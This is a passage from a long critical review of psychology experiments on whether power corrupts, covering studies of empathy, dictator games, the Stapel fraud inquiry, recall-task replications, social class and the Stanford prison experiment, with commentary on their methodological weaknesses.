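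Even if power reduces motor resonance, it may not reduce compassion. The person squeezing the ball is not suffering and needs no help, and we can pity someone who is lying still. Farwaha and Obhi concede in their Instagram study that direct evidence linking this motor activity to empathy is scarce. *The social relevance and the temporal constraints of motor resonance in humans* describes an experiment with 35 people in which those with stronger motor resonance scored higher on emotional empathy. But the resonance appeared only when they watched a hand reach out to grasp another person, not when it grasped an object, and squeezing a ball is more like grasping an object. Powerful people might also respond less because they find the video dull and pay less attention to it.

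### Unable or uninterested?

According to The Varsity, Inzlicht believes that everyone, including powerful people, has the mental apparatus for empathy and that using it depends on motivation. If he is right, a powerful person who ignores someone's distress could notice it if she wanted to.

Van Kleef and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their conversations. They asked listeners to estimate how distressed the talker had felt, and compared the estimates with the talker's own ratings. The correlation was 0.22 for more powerful listeners and 0.24 for less powerful ones. But the more powerful listeners were less interested in getting to know their partners, and once the researchers accounted for this, the link between the talker's distress and the less powerful listeners' reactions disappeared. Talkers also felt less connected to more powerful listeners.

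This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because neither group judged distress well (the correlations were 0.22 and 0.24), which makes a difference between them hard to find. A more sensitive analysis suggested that powerful listeners may have been somewhat less accurate, but the result was not statistically significant. The researchers measured interest in the partner after the conversation, so cause and effect are unclear. Powerful listeners may have felt little because they did not want a new friend, or they may not have wanted to befriend someone whose story had not moved them.

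A better test is to change what powerful people are trying to do. If power impaired the ability to notice others, giving powerful people a reason to pay attention should not help much. Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park reported in 2001 that powerful people were better than others at telling people apart as individuals. In 2006 they put people in charge of simulated organisations. According to Guinote, those running a people-centred organisation paid more attention to their subordinates than those running a product-centred one. Both groups had power, so the difference must have come from their goals.

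Guinote gives other examples of powerful people noticing what is useful to them. They are often more accurate than powerless people about the qualities that matter for a task. In one study they were better at identifying sexualised images of the opposite sex, even when the images were upside down. In the internship experiment, people whose opinion counted towards the decision spent longer reading details that fitted ethnic stereotypes about the applicants, which would not help them see each applicant as an individual.

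On the whole, motivation explains these results better than a loss of ability, and it also explains why experiments on power and accuracy disagree. But laboratory experiments last an hour or so, so they could not detect an ability that declines over years. A chief executive who has had no reason to read other people's faces for twenty years might get worse at it through lack of practice.

If powerful people notice less because they are less motivated to, other people can do something about it. In three experiments, Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues (*A matter of focus*, 2016) found that people who had focused on another person before receiving power felt more responsible than people who had focused on themselves. Imagining themselves in the other person's place did not have this effect. People who feel more responsible may still not act more responsibly.

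Powerful people also watch others' emotions more closely when their position is unstable or seems illegitimate, according to evidence Guinote cites. A minister who fears a revolt may notice when his cabinet colleagues frown. His attention depends on their ability to threaten him, and he may use what he learns to decide whom to dismiss.

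## Do people given power over others take more for themselves?

Someone who overlooks other people's feelings may still treat them fairly, so researchers have also given people power and recorded what they do with it. The psychologist David Kipnis published one of the earliest experiments of this kind, *Does Power Corrupt?*, in 1972. According to *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers from a distance. Half had a boss's powers, such as giving raises, cutting pay and transferring workers, while the other half could only try to persuade them.

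The students with power relied on persuasion in only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker (16 per cent). Using their powers instead was not misconduct, since companies give supervisors such powers to use. But these students also rated their workers significantly lower than the other students did, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they thought the worker was worth. Students without power were almost three times as likely to attribute the workers' effort to the workers' own motivation. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet their worker for a coffee or a coke, 35 per cent of the students with power said yes, compared with 79 per cent of those without.

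These results suggest one way power could reduce respect. A supervisor who gets work done with raises and threats may conclude that these produced the work and that the worker deserves little credit. But the evidence is thin. With 14 students in each group, the percentages correspond to 5 and 11 people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 5 times in 100. Some students may simply have felt awkward about having coffee with someone whose pay they had just threatened to cut. Kipnis measured how supervisors treated their workers and what they thought of them, not whether they took more for themselves.

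In MacLellan's own replication, an undergraduate thesis, seven students sent emails to two fictitious workers who were supposedly solving sudoku puzzles in the next room. Only 2 of the 28 messages contained a threat, and MacLellan suggested that managers had become less willing to use power openly since 1972. But his figure is not comparable with Kipnis's, because he counted only threats, and every student who had the power to offer a raise did so. Seven people are also too few to show a change either way.

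### Leaders who set everyone's pay

The strongest evidence that giving people more power makes them take more comes from *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015). The study used versions of the dictator game in which a randomly chosen leader decided what everyone earned.

They defined power as the number of people a leader controls and the range of things the leader can do to them, and varied the two separately. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some could choose between three ways of dividing the money, while others had a fourth, more selfish option. The instructions referred to the options only by number, apart from calling the first one the default. The payoffs in points were as follows, with 100 points worth $5.60:

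| Leader's choice | With one follower | With three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Leader 220, follower 190 | Leader 220, each follower 190 |
| Even split | Leader 210, follower 210 | Leader 210, each follower 210 |
| Selfish | Leader 270, follower 130 | Leader 270, each follower 170 |
| Very selfish (only for leaders with four options) | Leader 370, follower 10 | Leader 370, each follower 130 |

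If a leader with one follower picks the selfish option instead of the default, she gains 50 points ($2.80) and her follower loses 60 ($3.36). Their combined earnings fall from 410 points to 400, so she takes a larger share of a smaller total. If she has three followers, she still gains 50 points, but they split the 60-point loss, so each loses only 20. The very selfish option gains her 150 points and costs her followers 180 in total, so in every case followers lose six points for every five the leader gains.

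In the first study, 478 business students at a Swiss university took part, 162 of them as leaders. Each leader made one decision, knowing that their anonymous followers were sitting in the same room. Bendahan and colleagues estimated how likely leaders were to choose one of the selfish options:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

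The difference between the least and most powerful leaders was large, with a *d* of about 0.9. A selection effect cannot explain it, because power was assigned at random. It also cannot be explained by powerful people behaving badly because they no longer need others, since even the least powerful leaders had nothing to fear from their followers and nothing to gain by pleasing them.

However, the experiment changed more than the leaders' power. Leaders with three followers could tell themselves that each person would lose only 20 points. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that real corruption often works the same way, since an official who steals from the treasury takes very little from each taxpayer. The fourth option also tripled the amount a leader could gain by being selfish, and may have made the ordinary selfish option look moderate. Leaders might therefore have taken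 more because the deal was more tempting, even if power had not changed their attitudes. Bendahan and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a leader's options towards one follower stay the same while the leader gains more followers and options elsewhere.

### Leaders who knew what they ought to do

The second study tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked the participants what a responsible leader would choose. About 81 per cent said the default, 16 per cent the even split and 3 per cent the selfish option. The researchers then announced these results.

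The 168 leaders in this study made five decisions in each of three stages. In the first stage, each leader had one follower and three options. The researchers then randomly picked 72 leaders and gave them two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third. Nothing changed for the other leaders. Leaders earned between $35 and $98 in total, so the stakes were high for students.

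Among the leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds rose from 20 per cent in the first stage to 25 per cent in the second and 39 per cent in the third. Among the others it was 14, 13 and 15 per cent. Most of the leaders' increase came in the third stage, when they could gain three times as much by being selfish. The smaller increase in the second stage, when they gained only followers, was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). The larger reward may therefore explain much of the result.

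Bendahan and colleagues also counted how many leaders acted consistently with their earlier answers. Of the leaders who had rejected the selfish option in the poll, 47 per cent of those with less power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with more. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of power, because the leaders who were about to gain power happened to be more selfish in the first stage. Breaking the rule also did not require extra power, since more than half of the leaders who controlled a single follower did so at least once.

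The students had completed a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier, and those who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start. Gaining power increased selfish choices, and Bendahan and colleagues detected no difference in the size of the increase between more and less honest leaders. They concluded that honesty "did not shield leaders" from the effect of power. The increase was larger in leaders with more testosterone.

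Honest leaders were still taking less than dishonest ones at the end. Across all the leaders, the correlation between honesty and selfish choices was −0.30 in the first stage and −0.22 in the third. Only 72 leaders gained power, so the study could have missed a modest protective effect of honesty. But if honesty does not protect against the effect of power, that counts against the view that power only reveals existing character. On that view, the gap between honest and dishonest people should widen as they gain power.

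### Does power change how people think about right and wrong?

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) used the same game to test whether power affects moral reasoning. They drew on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people develop through six stages of moral reasoning. At the lowest, people judge an action by what they will get out of it. In the middle stages they care about other people's approval and about laws and rules, and at the highest they reason from general principles of justice. Later researchers have argued that people keep the simpler ways of reasoning and sometimes return to them. If they are right, power might cause people to return to simpler reasoning.

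Giurge and colleagues randomly assigned 177 business students to lead one or three followers and to choose from three or four options. Leaders with more followers used less principled moral reasoning. Leaders with more options behaved more selfishly, but changes in their moral reasoning did not explain this. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that having more followers makes leaders more selfish by making their reasoning less principled.

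The two components of power may therefore work differently. Having more options seems to let people act on self-interest they already had, while controlling more people may change how they think. Only the second would corrupt people in the sense of making them worse. This explanation is weakest in linking thought to action, since earlier studies that Giurge and colleagues cite generally found only weak correlations between people's moral reasoning and their selfish behavior.

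### Bosses and kings

The followers in these games could do nothing, but real subordinates can anticipate what a powerful person will do. The economists James Cox and James Walker and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied this in *Bosses and Kings* (2011). Three people first decided how much money to put into a common fund or, in other versions, how much to take out of one. Money in the fund was worth more to the group than money in private hands. A fourth person saw these decisions before making their own. This person was either a "boss", who had the same options as the others and whose only advantage was going last, or a "king", who could also take everything the others had put in or left behind. A king who cared only about money would take it all.

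In a 2013 paper with Vjollca Sadiraj, the three researchers compared groups that started with money in private hands and groups that started with it in the common fund, with the same possible payoffs. Groups of equals did about equally well either way. But when one member had more power, groups earned significantly less if the money started in the fund, where cooperating meant not taking it. The powerful member's greed may be only part of the reason. People who expect that member to empty the fund have good reason to take what they can first, so unchecked power can make a group poorer even before the powerful person acts.

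### Entitlement

One way power might make people take more is by making them feel entitled. They may feel that they deserve more than others, or that rules that bind other people do not apply to them.

Kipnis's experiment suggests how the first kind might develop. A manager who believes her team performed well because of her supervision will think she has earned a larger share of the bonus. Winning a position by competition should strengthen this feeling, as Berger and colleagues suggested for overconfident leaders. Bendahan and colleagues appointed their leaders by chance, so those leaders had little reason to feel deserving.

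Bendahan and colleagues describe something close to the second kind in a simple model. Written with slightly different symbols, a leader's satisfaction from taking an amount *x* is:

*U* = *L* + *g* × *x* − *c* × (the part of *x* above *n*)

Here *L* is the money she starts with, *g* is what she gains from each unit she takes, and *n* is the most that people consider acceptable. Each unit above that limit causes her discomfort *c*, which the model assumes falls as her power rises. If each unit is worth £5 to her and each unit above the limit feels as bad as losing £6, she will take exactly what the norm allows. If power reduces the discomfort to £4, every further unit leaves her £1 better off, so she will take as much as she can. In this model, a small drop in discomfort can be enough to make someone who fully obeyed a norm ignore it.

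But the experiments did not measure this discomfort, so we don't know that power reduced it. A leader who takes the selfish option might feel entitled to it, or might feel as guilty as ever and decide that the money is worth it. Researchers could test this by asking leaders again, after the game, what a responsible leader should choose. Leaders should condemn the selfish option less than before if they came to feel entitled to it, but not if they only gave in to temptation. Bendahan and colleagues don't report asking this, so their conclusion that honest leaders "changed their moral perspectives" goes beyond their evidence. Experiments on hypocrisy test the idea more directly by comparing what people permit themselves with what they permit others.

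### Evidence against a general effect

If power generally made people more selfish, it should also make them less helpful. Zhu, He and Sun (2024) tested this in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, a meta-analysis of experiments that briefly made people feel powerful or powerless. Across 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, power had no significant effect on behaviour that benefits others, such as helping, donating and cooperating.

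The average effect was close to zero both when researchers gave people a role or control over resources (Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same as *d*, was −0.10) and when they had people recall or imagine having power (−0.03), so a weak method does not seem to explain the small average. But the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular situation. Given the variation that Zhu and colleagues report, the true effect would lie between −0.8 and 0.6 in about two thirds of settings.

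Much of the variation depended on whether others could see what people did. Power made people considerably more prosocial when their behaviour was visible (0.75, confidence interval 0.32 to 1.17). It seemed to make them less prosocial when their behaviour was hidden, though the interval just included zero (−0.37, −0.76 to 0.02). In one experiment, with 35 people in each group, power increased visible donations by 0.50 and reduced hidden ones by 0.52. Powerful people were also more helpful when an appeal stressed what they would gain (0.72), but not when it stressed the benefit to others (−0.07). PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* reports a much weaker version of the same pattern for social class.

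These comparisons rest on few studies. Only 10 effects concerned visible behaviour and 13 hidden behaviour, while the other 83 came from experiments that did not make clear which it was. Four of the ten visible effects, including the three largest, appear to come from two experiments that Zhu and colleagues counted twice, once from a Chinese thesis and once from an English article with the same sample sizes and proportion of women. The other six are also positive, ranging from 0.45 to 1.04.

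Five of the 13 effects on hidden helping are negative, but their confidence intervals are centred on the corresponding positive number. Zhu and colleagues probably reversed the estimates so that a positive number would always mean more helping, and forgot to reverse the intervals. If the estimates have the wrong sign instead, most of the evidence that power reduces hidden helping would disappear.

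*Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the idea that powerful people help in order to look good, because it examined behaviour that would not improve a person's status. Among 150 people playing an anonymous dictator game, those who felt more powerful gave more, while those who felt they had more status gave less. In another study of 1,135 people, those with higher status on Twitter took longer to speak up for others.

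But the dictator game result is a correlation between giving and how powerful people felt, and people who feel powerful may also be richer or happier. The claim in the title also compares power with status, so it could be true even if power had no effect on helping, as long as status reduced it. The effect of power can also depend on status. Cho and Fast (2018), in *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful*, randomly assigned power and status to 142 people and found that lacking status made powerful people less helpful but made no difference to powerless people. An experiment that gives people power without status may therefore find more selfishness than one that gives them both.

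### How both sets of results can be true

Power may increase both helping and taking, as the points games run by Galinsky and colleagues suggested, so a finding that powerful people are just as willing as others to donate to charity would not show that they are equally reluctant to steal. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis measured whether people would help, donate or cooperate. Bendahan and colleagues tested moral restraint more directly by measuring whether people would harm others for money.

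The leaders in Bendahan's games were also anonymous, so nobody could praise them for choosing the even split or blame them for the selfish option. Their behaviour therefore belongs with the hidden behaviour in the meta-analysis, where the average effect of power was negative. A mayor might pay for a homeless shelter when reporters are watching and overcharge the city for his travel when nobody checks the receipts. An average across both kinds of behaviour could be zero even though power had affected each.

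The idea that power removes the need to behave well explains only part of this pattern. It explains why powerful people would behave worse in private, but not why they would behave better than powerless people in public. They may have more of a reputation to protect, or feel that others expect generosity from someone in their position. Either way, they still depend on other people, if only for admiration.

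## How far can the laboratory evidence be trusted?

If power makes people feel entitled, they should judge themselves more leniently than they judge others. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) tested this in five experiments in *Power Increases Hypocrisy*. In the first, also described in National Geographic's *Power breed hypocrisy*, 61 students recalled a time when they had felt powerful or powerless. Those who recalled having power were less tolerant of people who overclaim on travel expenses, but they were more likely to lie about their own scores when they rolled two dice in private to decide how many lottery tickets they would get. In the next three experiments, powerful people judged other people's offences more strictly than their own. In the fifth, people with illegitimate power were stricter with themselves than with others.

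This is less direct evidence that power changes people's moral judgement than it seems, because nobody in the first experiment gained power. That experiment also had no neutral group. One of the three authors, Diederik Stapel, turned out to have invented data for dozens of other papers.

### The Stapel inquiry

Stapel was a social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Three young researchers there reported him in 2011, and the three universities where he had worked each set up a committee to examine his publications. Willem Levelt, who chaired the Tilburg committee, said that 55 of the 137 publications were fraudulent and that another 10 showed serious evidence of fraud.

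In *Falende wetenschap* (2012), their final report, the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees distinguished between publications in which they had established fraud and those in which fraud "could not be established". They reached these conclusions about Stapel's papers on power, and about a paper on judges that he wrote with Joris Lammers, the first author of the hypocrisy paper:

| Paper | Conclusion |
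|---|---|
| *Power increases hypocrisy* (2010) | Fraud not established |
| *How power influences moral thinking* (2009) | Fraud not established |
| *Power increases infidelity among men and women* (2011) | Fraud not established |
| *Power increases dehumanization* (2011) | Fraud not established |
| *Differentiating social and personal power* (2009) | Fraud not established |
| *Power and behavioral approach orientation in existing power relations* (2010) | Fraud not established |
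| *Racist biases in legal decisions are reduced by a justice focus* (2011) | Fraud established |

Stapel admitted that the paper on judges was fraudulent. He had supposedly collected its data himself. The committees concluded that none of his co-authors was complicit in the fraud.

A finding of "not established" did not clear a paper. The committees required proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the Tilburg committee had data for only 38 of the 46 experimental articles it assessed. The committees' definition of fraud covered inventing or altering data or results, and misdescribing an experiment on crucial points, but not other serious breaches of good practice. It would be wrong to call the hypocrisy experiments fraudulent, but the inquiry gives us no reason to believe their results.

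Independent replication is a better guide. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated an experiment from one of the other papers with 295 people instead of 113. The original found that both influence over others and freedom from others' influence made people bolder, but the replication did not. It did find that people with influence over others stereotyped less than people with freedom from others' influence, but neither group differed significantly from a neutral group.

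### What the recall task changes

The power recall task is meant to make participants feel powerful, but researchers often check whether it worked by asking how powerful participants felt during the event they described. A high score shows that participants followed the instructions, but it doesn't show that they felt powerful after describing the event.

Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tested a claim that feeling powerful makes people much better at golf and darts (*d* of about 0.7). They found several signs that the writing task meant to make people feel powerful may not work as intended. First, 73 students wrote about having power or about an ordinary interaction from the day before, then took eight putts from 1.5 metres. The power group holed an average of 4.25 and the others 4.05. When another 70 students putted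 from twice as far away, the averages were 2.31 and 1.71, and the difference was not significant. In two online experiments, people traced shapes with a cursor that moved as if in a mirror, and power made almost no difference.

Across these four experiments, with 603 people, the effect was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.22. About half of these people searched a grid of letters for words such as "boss" and "authority", another common way to make people think about power, instead of doing the recall task. Adding the original experiments raises the estimate to 0.19, but that estimate gives full weight to two small studies with unusually large effects.

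Golf has little to do with morality, but these experiments do tell us something about the recall task. Independent readers found far more power in the power group's essays than in the others (*d* = 3.7), but the groups' own ratings of how much in charge they had felt during the event differed by only 0.4. Earlier studies that asked straight after the essay had found a difference of 2.5. Cusack and colleagues asked after the golf or the tracing, so the memory may have lost much of its effect within minutes.

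The differences in putting performance also did not match the differences in power, since the largest came in the experiment where the essays differed least. Cusack and colleagues suggest that people may find it more engaging to write about having power than about an ordinary day, and their preliminary follow-up work pointed to small differences in excitement. A happier or more alert participant might act more boldly without feeling more powerful.

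The task may also give away the purpose of a study, as Sturm and Antonakis feared. In the online experiment that used it, 11 of the 210 participants guessed that the study was about power or control and performance, ten of them in the power group. Excluding them and others who failed quality checks hardly changed the results. But people who guess a study's purpose can behave as expected much more easily in a study of selfishness, by keeping more money or approving of speeding, than in a golf study, where they would have to putt better.

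### Does it matter how easily people remember?

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, defend the task by arguing that people who easily remember having power take that ease as a sign that they are powerful, while people who have to search for an example may conclude that they aren't. A replication could therefore fail because its participants, such as prisoners or students in exam week, struggled to remember having power.

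Four online experiments involved 545 Americans. In the first three, people recalled having or lacking power, then answered one question per experiment: how confident they felt, how quickly they would obey a landlord who asked them to move out, or whether speeding was acceptable if they were late. The speeding question came from the hypocrisy paper. People then rated how easy the memory had been to retrieve. In all three, power had a larger effect on those who found it easy.

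In the fourth experiment, the researchers made the task easy by asking for two examples or hard by asking for eight. Among people asked for two, those who wrote about having power felt much more confident than those who wrote about lacking it (*d* = 1.03). Among people asked for eight, the difference almost disappeared (*d* = 0.11).

This is reasonable evidence about confidence but much weaker evidence about morality. In the experiments on disobedience and attitudes to speeding, power had no significant overall effect, although participants rated the task above 5 out of 7 for ease on average. If the task has no clear effect on people who find it as easy as the average participant does, difficulty cannot be the main reason replications fail.

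The speeding result also came mostly from people who had recalled lacking power. The published figures imply that, in this group, acceptance of speeding was 0.90 points lower on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation increase in how easy people found the task. Among people who had recalled having power, it was only 0.12 points higher. There is little sign here that remembering power easily makes people less law-abiding, though remembering powerlessness easily may make them more so.

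The researchers measured ease after the other answers in the first three experiments, so those answers may have affected the ratings. They assigned ease at random only in the fourth experiment, which did not measure anything moral. That experiment ended with 116 people in the easy groups and 86 in the hard ones, which suggests that some people gave up on the hard version. Lammers and colleagues argue that it answers the worry that participants guessed the purpose, because people asked for eight examples had the strongest hint but showed the weakest effect. That is a fair point, though frustration could have cancelled out any wish to give the expected answers.

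The defence also relies on wider research on ease of recall. In a classic experiment, people who had to list 12 examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who listed six. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined many such studies and found a medium-sized effect, although publication bias had inflated the standard result by up to a third. But Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reports that the effect did not appear in a large national sample or in the first preregistered replication of the classic experiment. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, by Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, describes two preregistered experiments with 392 people. The experiments succeeded in making recall easier or harder, but this did not affect how much people liked things they had seen paired with pleasant or unpleasant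 ones.

Lammers and colleagues may still be right. Testing their claim would require a preregistered study that varies ease at random and gives people a real chance to cheat.

### When the powerless make the difference

Suppose that people divide £10 with a stranger. Those who have recalled having power keep an average of £7, and those who have recalled lacking it keep £6. A researcher might conclude that power makes people greedy. But without a neutral group, at least two explanations fit equally well:

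| | Recalled having power | Neutral | Recalled lacking power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power makes people greedier | £7 | £6 | £6 |
| Powerlessness makes people more generous | £7 | £7 | £6 |

In the second case, power has not corrupted anyone, because the whole difference comes from people who have just remembered a time when someone had power over them, and who may be more anxious to please.

Most studies of power lack a neutral group for comparison. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) examined 399 studies and found that 64 per cent compared only high and low power, while 17 per cent included high-power, low-power and neutral groups. Another 71 studies compared high power with a neutral group, but only three compared low power with one. In the studies without a neutral group, researchers attributed the difference to high power alone in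 52.5 per cent of cases and to low power alone in 6.2 per cent.

Leaving out the neutral group can also hide an effect. In two experiments, Schaerer and colleagues found that powerful and powerless people were equally inclined to treat others as tools. They argue that any unequal relationship encourages people to think about what they can get out of it. If so, a study that compared only bosses with subordinates would find no difference, even if both behaved worse than equals.

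### Rich drivers and coached guards

Some researchers study social class, which they treat as similar to power. The best-known example is *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012), by Paul Piff, Daniel Stancato and colleagues. They watched traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that people in expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers at a junction and pedestrians at a crossing. In another of their seven studies, 195 adults watched a computer roll a die five times and reported the total, which affected their chance of winning $50. The total was always 12, so anyone who reported more had cheated. People who placed themselves in a higher social class reported higher totals.

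All seven of Piff and colleagues' studies supported their prediction, which the psychologist Gregory Francis thought was too good to be true. He estimated from the sample and effect sizes that all seven had only about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding. For example, that would be the chance if each study had a 57 per cent chance of a significant result (0.57⁷ ≈ 0.02). He suspected that the researchers had left out unsuccessful studies or analyses. Piff and colleagues replied that such calculations are unreliable for so few studies.

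Later results are mixed. In the seventh study, thinking about the benefits of greed had made lower-class people as willing to behave unethically as upper-class people. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) tried four times to repeat this study and did not find the same pattern. But in Las Vegas, Coughenour and colleagues (2020) again found that drivers of expensive cars were less likely to stop for pedestrians. The economists James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop delivered envelopes, some visibly containing cash, to the wrong households in a Dutch city. Rich households returned more of them than poor households did. After accounting for the poor households' greater need for money and the other pressures of poverty, the economists found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others.

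Even if the original findings are right, they provide little evidence about power. Every driver at a crossing has much the same power over a pedestrian, whatever the car cost. The studies suggest at most that richer people use this power less considerately, and they don't show whether wealth made them that way.

The Stanford prison experiment randomly gave some participants power over others. In August 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo paid male students $15 a day to act as guards or prisoners in a university basement. The guards humiliated the prisoners and disturbed their sleep, and Zimbardo ended the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks. He argued that the situation had made ordinary young men cruel.

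Thibault Le Texier examined the experiment's archives for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the experimenters had told the guards what results they hoped for and how to treat the prisoners. Some of the rules came from a mock prison that David Jaffe, the student who played the warden, had previously run for a class. The guards thought that only the prisoners were being studied. Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Jay Van Bavel analysed a recording in which Jaffe urges a reluctant guard to be a "tough guard".

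Zimbardo replied that nobody had given the guards detailed instructions on how to be tough. The guards may well have invented some of the cruelty themselves. But the study had no uncoached guards for comparison, so we can't separate the effect of having power over prisoners from the effect of obeying the experimenters who paid them. Reicher and Haslam later ran a mock prison for the BBC with 15 men and did not coach the guards. The guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them. This small, televised study can't establish a general rule, but it shows that being a guard doesn't always make people cruel.

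### Which designs deserve the most weight

The table ranks the main designs, from strongest to weakest, by how well they can test whether power weakens moral restraint.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance gives people different amounts of control over others' money, and their choices are anonymous | Whether more power leads to more selfish choices | It lasts an hour or so, usually with students |
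| A near-random event, such as a very close election, puts some candidates in office | Whether holding real power for years changes conduct | It includes only people who sought power |
| Preregistered recall task with a neutral group | Whether remembering power changes behaviour | Nobody gains power, and people may guess the purpose |
| Survey of managers and subordinates | Whether people with real power behave differently | They may have differed beforehand |
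| Recall task with only high and low power | Whether the two groups differ | It can't show which group changed |
| Wealth or class in place of power | Whether richer people behave differently | Wealth is not the same as power over someone |
| Role-play with coached participants and no comparison group | What people will do in one situation | It can't show what caused their behaviour |

The first two designs, laboratory games and election studies, complement each other because games offer more control and elections involve power with real consequences. I rank surveys above recall tasks that lack a neutral comparison group because surveys at least include people who have power.

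A meta-analysis can't fix design flaws in the studies it combines. If the studies that Sabey and colleagues combined had no neutral group, even a precise average can't show whether the powerful or the powerless changed. Statistical corrections can reduce publication bias, but they depend on assumptions about unpublished studies. If participants in many studies guessed what the researchers wanted, pooling the results only gives a more precise estimate of the effect of those guesses.

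## Why does power make some people more considerate?

If power brings out existing aims, that could explain why Zhu and colleagues found an average effect close to zero for helping, since considerate people becoming kinder would offset selfish people becoming more selfish. Many people would like to do things, including kind things, that they lack the means or the nerve to do. A head teacher can pay for a poor pupil's school trip out of her budget or give her nephew a job, while a classroom assistant who wanted to do either could not.

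### The professor's chair

Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, distinguished two approaches to relationships. People with a communal orientation attend to others' needs without counting what they are owed, while people with an exchange orientation expect something back for each favour. The researchers predicted that communal people would associate power with responsibility for others, and exchange-oriented people with their own interests.

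In one of their three studies, students came to a professor's office and sat either in the professor's chair behind the desk or in the visitor's chair in front of it. Each student then chose which tasks to do from a set, some longer than others, and left the rest for another participant who had supposedly not arrived yet. Communal students took on more of the work when they sat in the professor's chair, while exchange-oriented students left more of it for the other person when they sat there.

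Every student had the same control over the tasks, whichever chair they sat in, so the result can't come from some students depending less on others. The chair could only bring the idea of power to mind, and the result suggests that this idea means different things to different people. But this also makes the study part of priming research, in which small cues are supposed to influence behaviour without people noticing, and much of this research has replicated badly. In Bargh's best-known priming experiment, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, but Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce this in 2012.

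### Moral identity

The effect of power may also depend on moral identity, which is how central being moral is to someone's view of themselves. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 students. In the survey, feeling powerful was associated with more self-interested behaviour among people with a weak moral identity, but with less among people with a strong one.

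Students did the power recall task, then played a game like the one Galinsky and colleagues used, in which each student could take up to 10 points from a shared pool. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whether their moral identity was strong or weak. Among students who had written about having power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

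This is the pattern the view predicts, and the experiment included a neutral group, which most studies of power lack. The two kinds of student differed only when they felt powerful, and the average across both kinds hardly changed.

DeCelles and colleagues also proposed that power has this effect by changing people's moral awareness, meaning whether they notice that a decision has a moral side. A manager drawing up the Christmas rota, for example, may treat it as a puzzle about staffing levels, or she may notice that the same two people worked last Christmas. In the study, feeling powerful increased moral awareness in people with a strong moral identity and reduced it in people with a weak one, and people with more awareness behaved less selfishly. The link between awareness and behaviour is the least certain, because the researchers could not assign moral awareness at random. Students who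 had already decided to take only a few points may have been more inclined to see the decision as a moral one.

### Trusting one's own thoughts

Chen and DeCelles relied on people's existing traits. Lamprinakos, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Power can increase but also decrease cheating*, tried to produce the same divergence in people they had assigned to groups at random. They used self-validation theory, which holds that people act on a thought only if they are confident in it. Feeling powerful makes people confident, and they may mistake this for confidence in whatever they have just been thinking. Power should therefore strengthen the influence of any thought that came shortly before it.

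In their second experiment, 345 online workers wrote down three positive or three negative thoughts that people might have if they cheated. They then recalled having or lacking power. After that, they had five minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10, at 20 cents for each grid they solved. At the end, a fake error message told them that the program had lost their answers and asked them to enter their own score. The program had in fact kept the answers, so the researchers could count how many extra grids each person claimed:

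| | Recalled having power | Recalled lacking power |
|---|---|---|
| Positive thoughts about cheating | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Negative thoughts about cheating | 2.6 | 4.4 |

The thoughts made a difference of 4.4 grids among people who had recalled having power, but only 1.4 among people who had recalled lacking it. A scrambled-word task with lottery tickets as the prize produced the same pattern. In an earlier experiment, 308 Greek students rated how likely they were to cheat on their partners, and the thoughts again made more of a difference among those who had recalled having power. But 103 of the 308 were not in a relationship, and another 62 did not say whether they were.

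The claim that power can push people in either direction has less support than the claim that it makes their thoughts matter more. Among the students, power significantly increased the intention to cheat after positive thoughts (*p* = 0.008), but the decrease after negative thoughts could have been chance (*p* = 0.08). The online workers did two tasks that measured actual cheating. Across both tasks combined, power significantly reduced cheating after negative thoughts (*p* = 0.03) but did not significantly increase it after positive ones (*p* = 0.13).

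Neither experiment had a neutral group, so the change may have come from people who had just remembered being powerless and therefore doubted their own thoughts. Lamprinakos and colleagues also did not measure people's confidence in their thoughts, because they feared that asking would reveal where the confidence came from. Their theory applies only when the thoughts come before the feeling of power. People who feel powerful before they consider a question should think less about it, because they are satisfied with their existing opinions.

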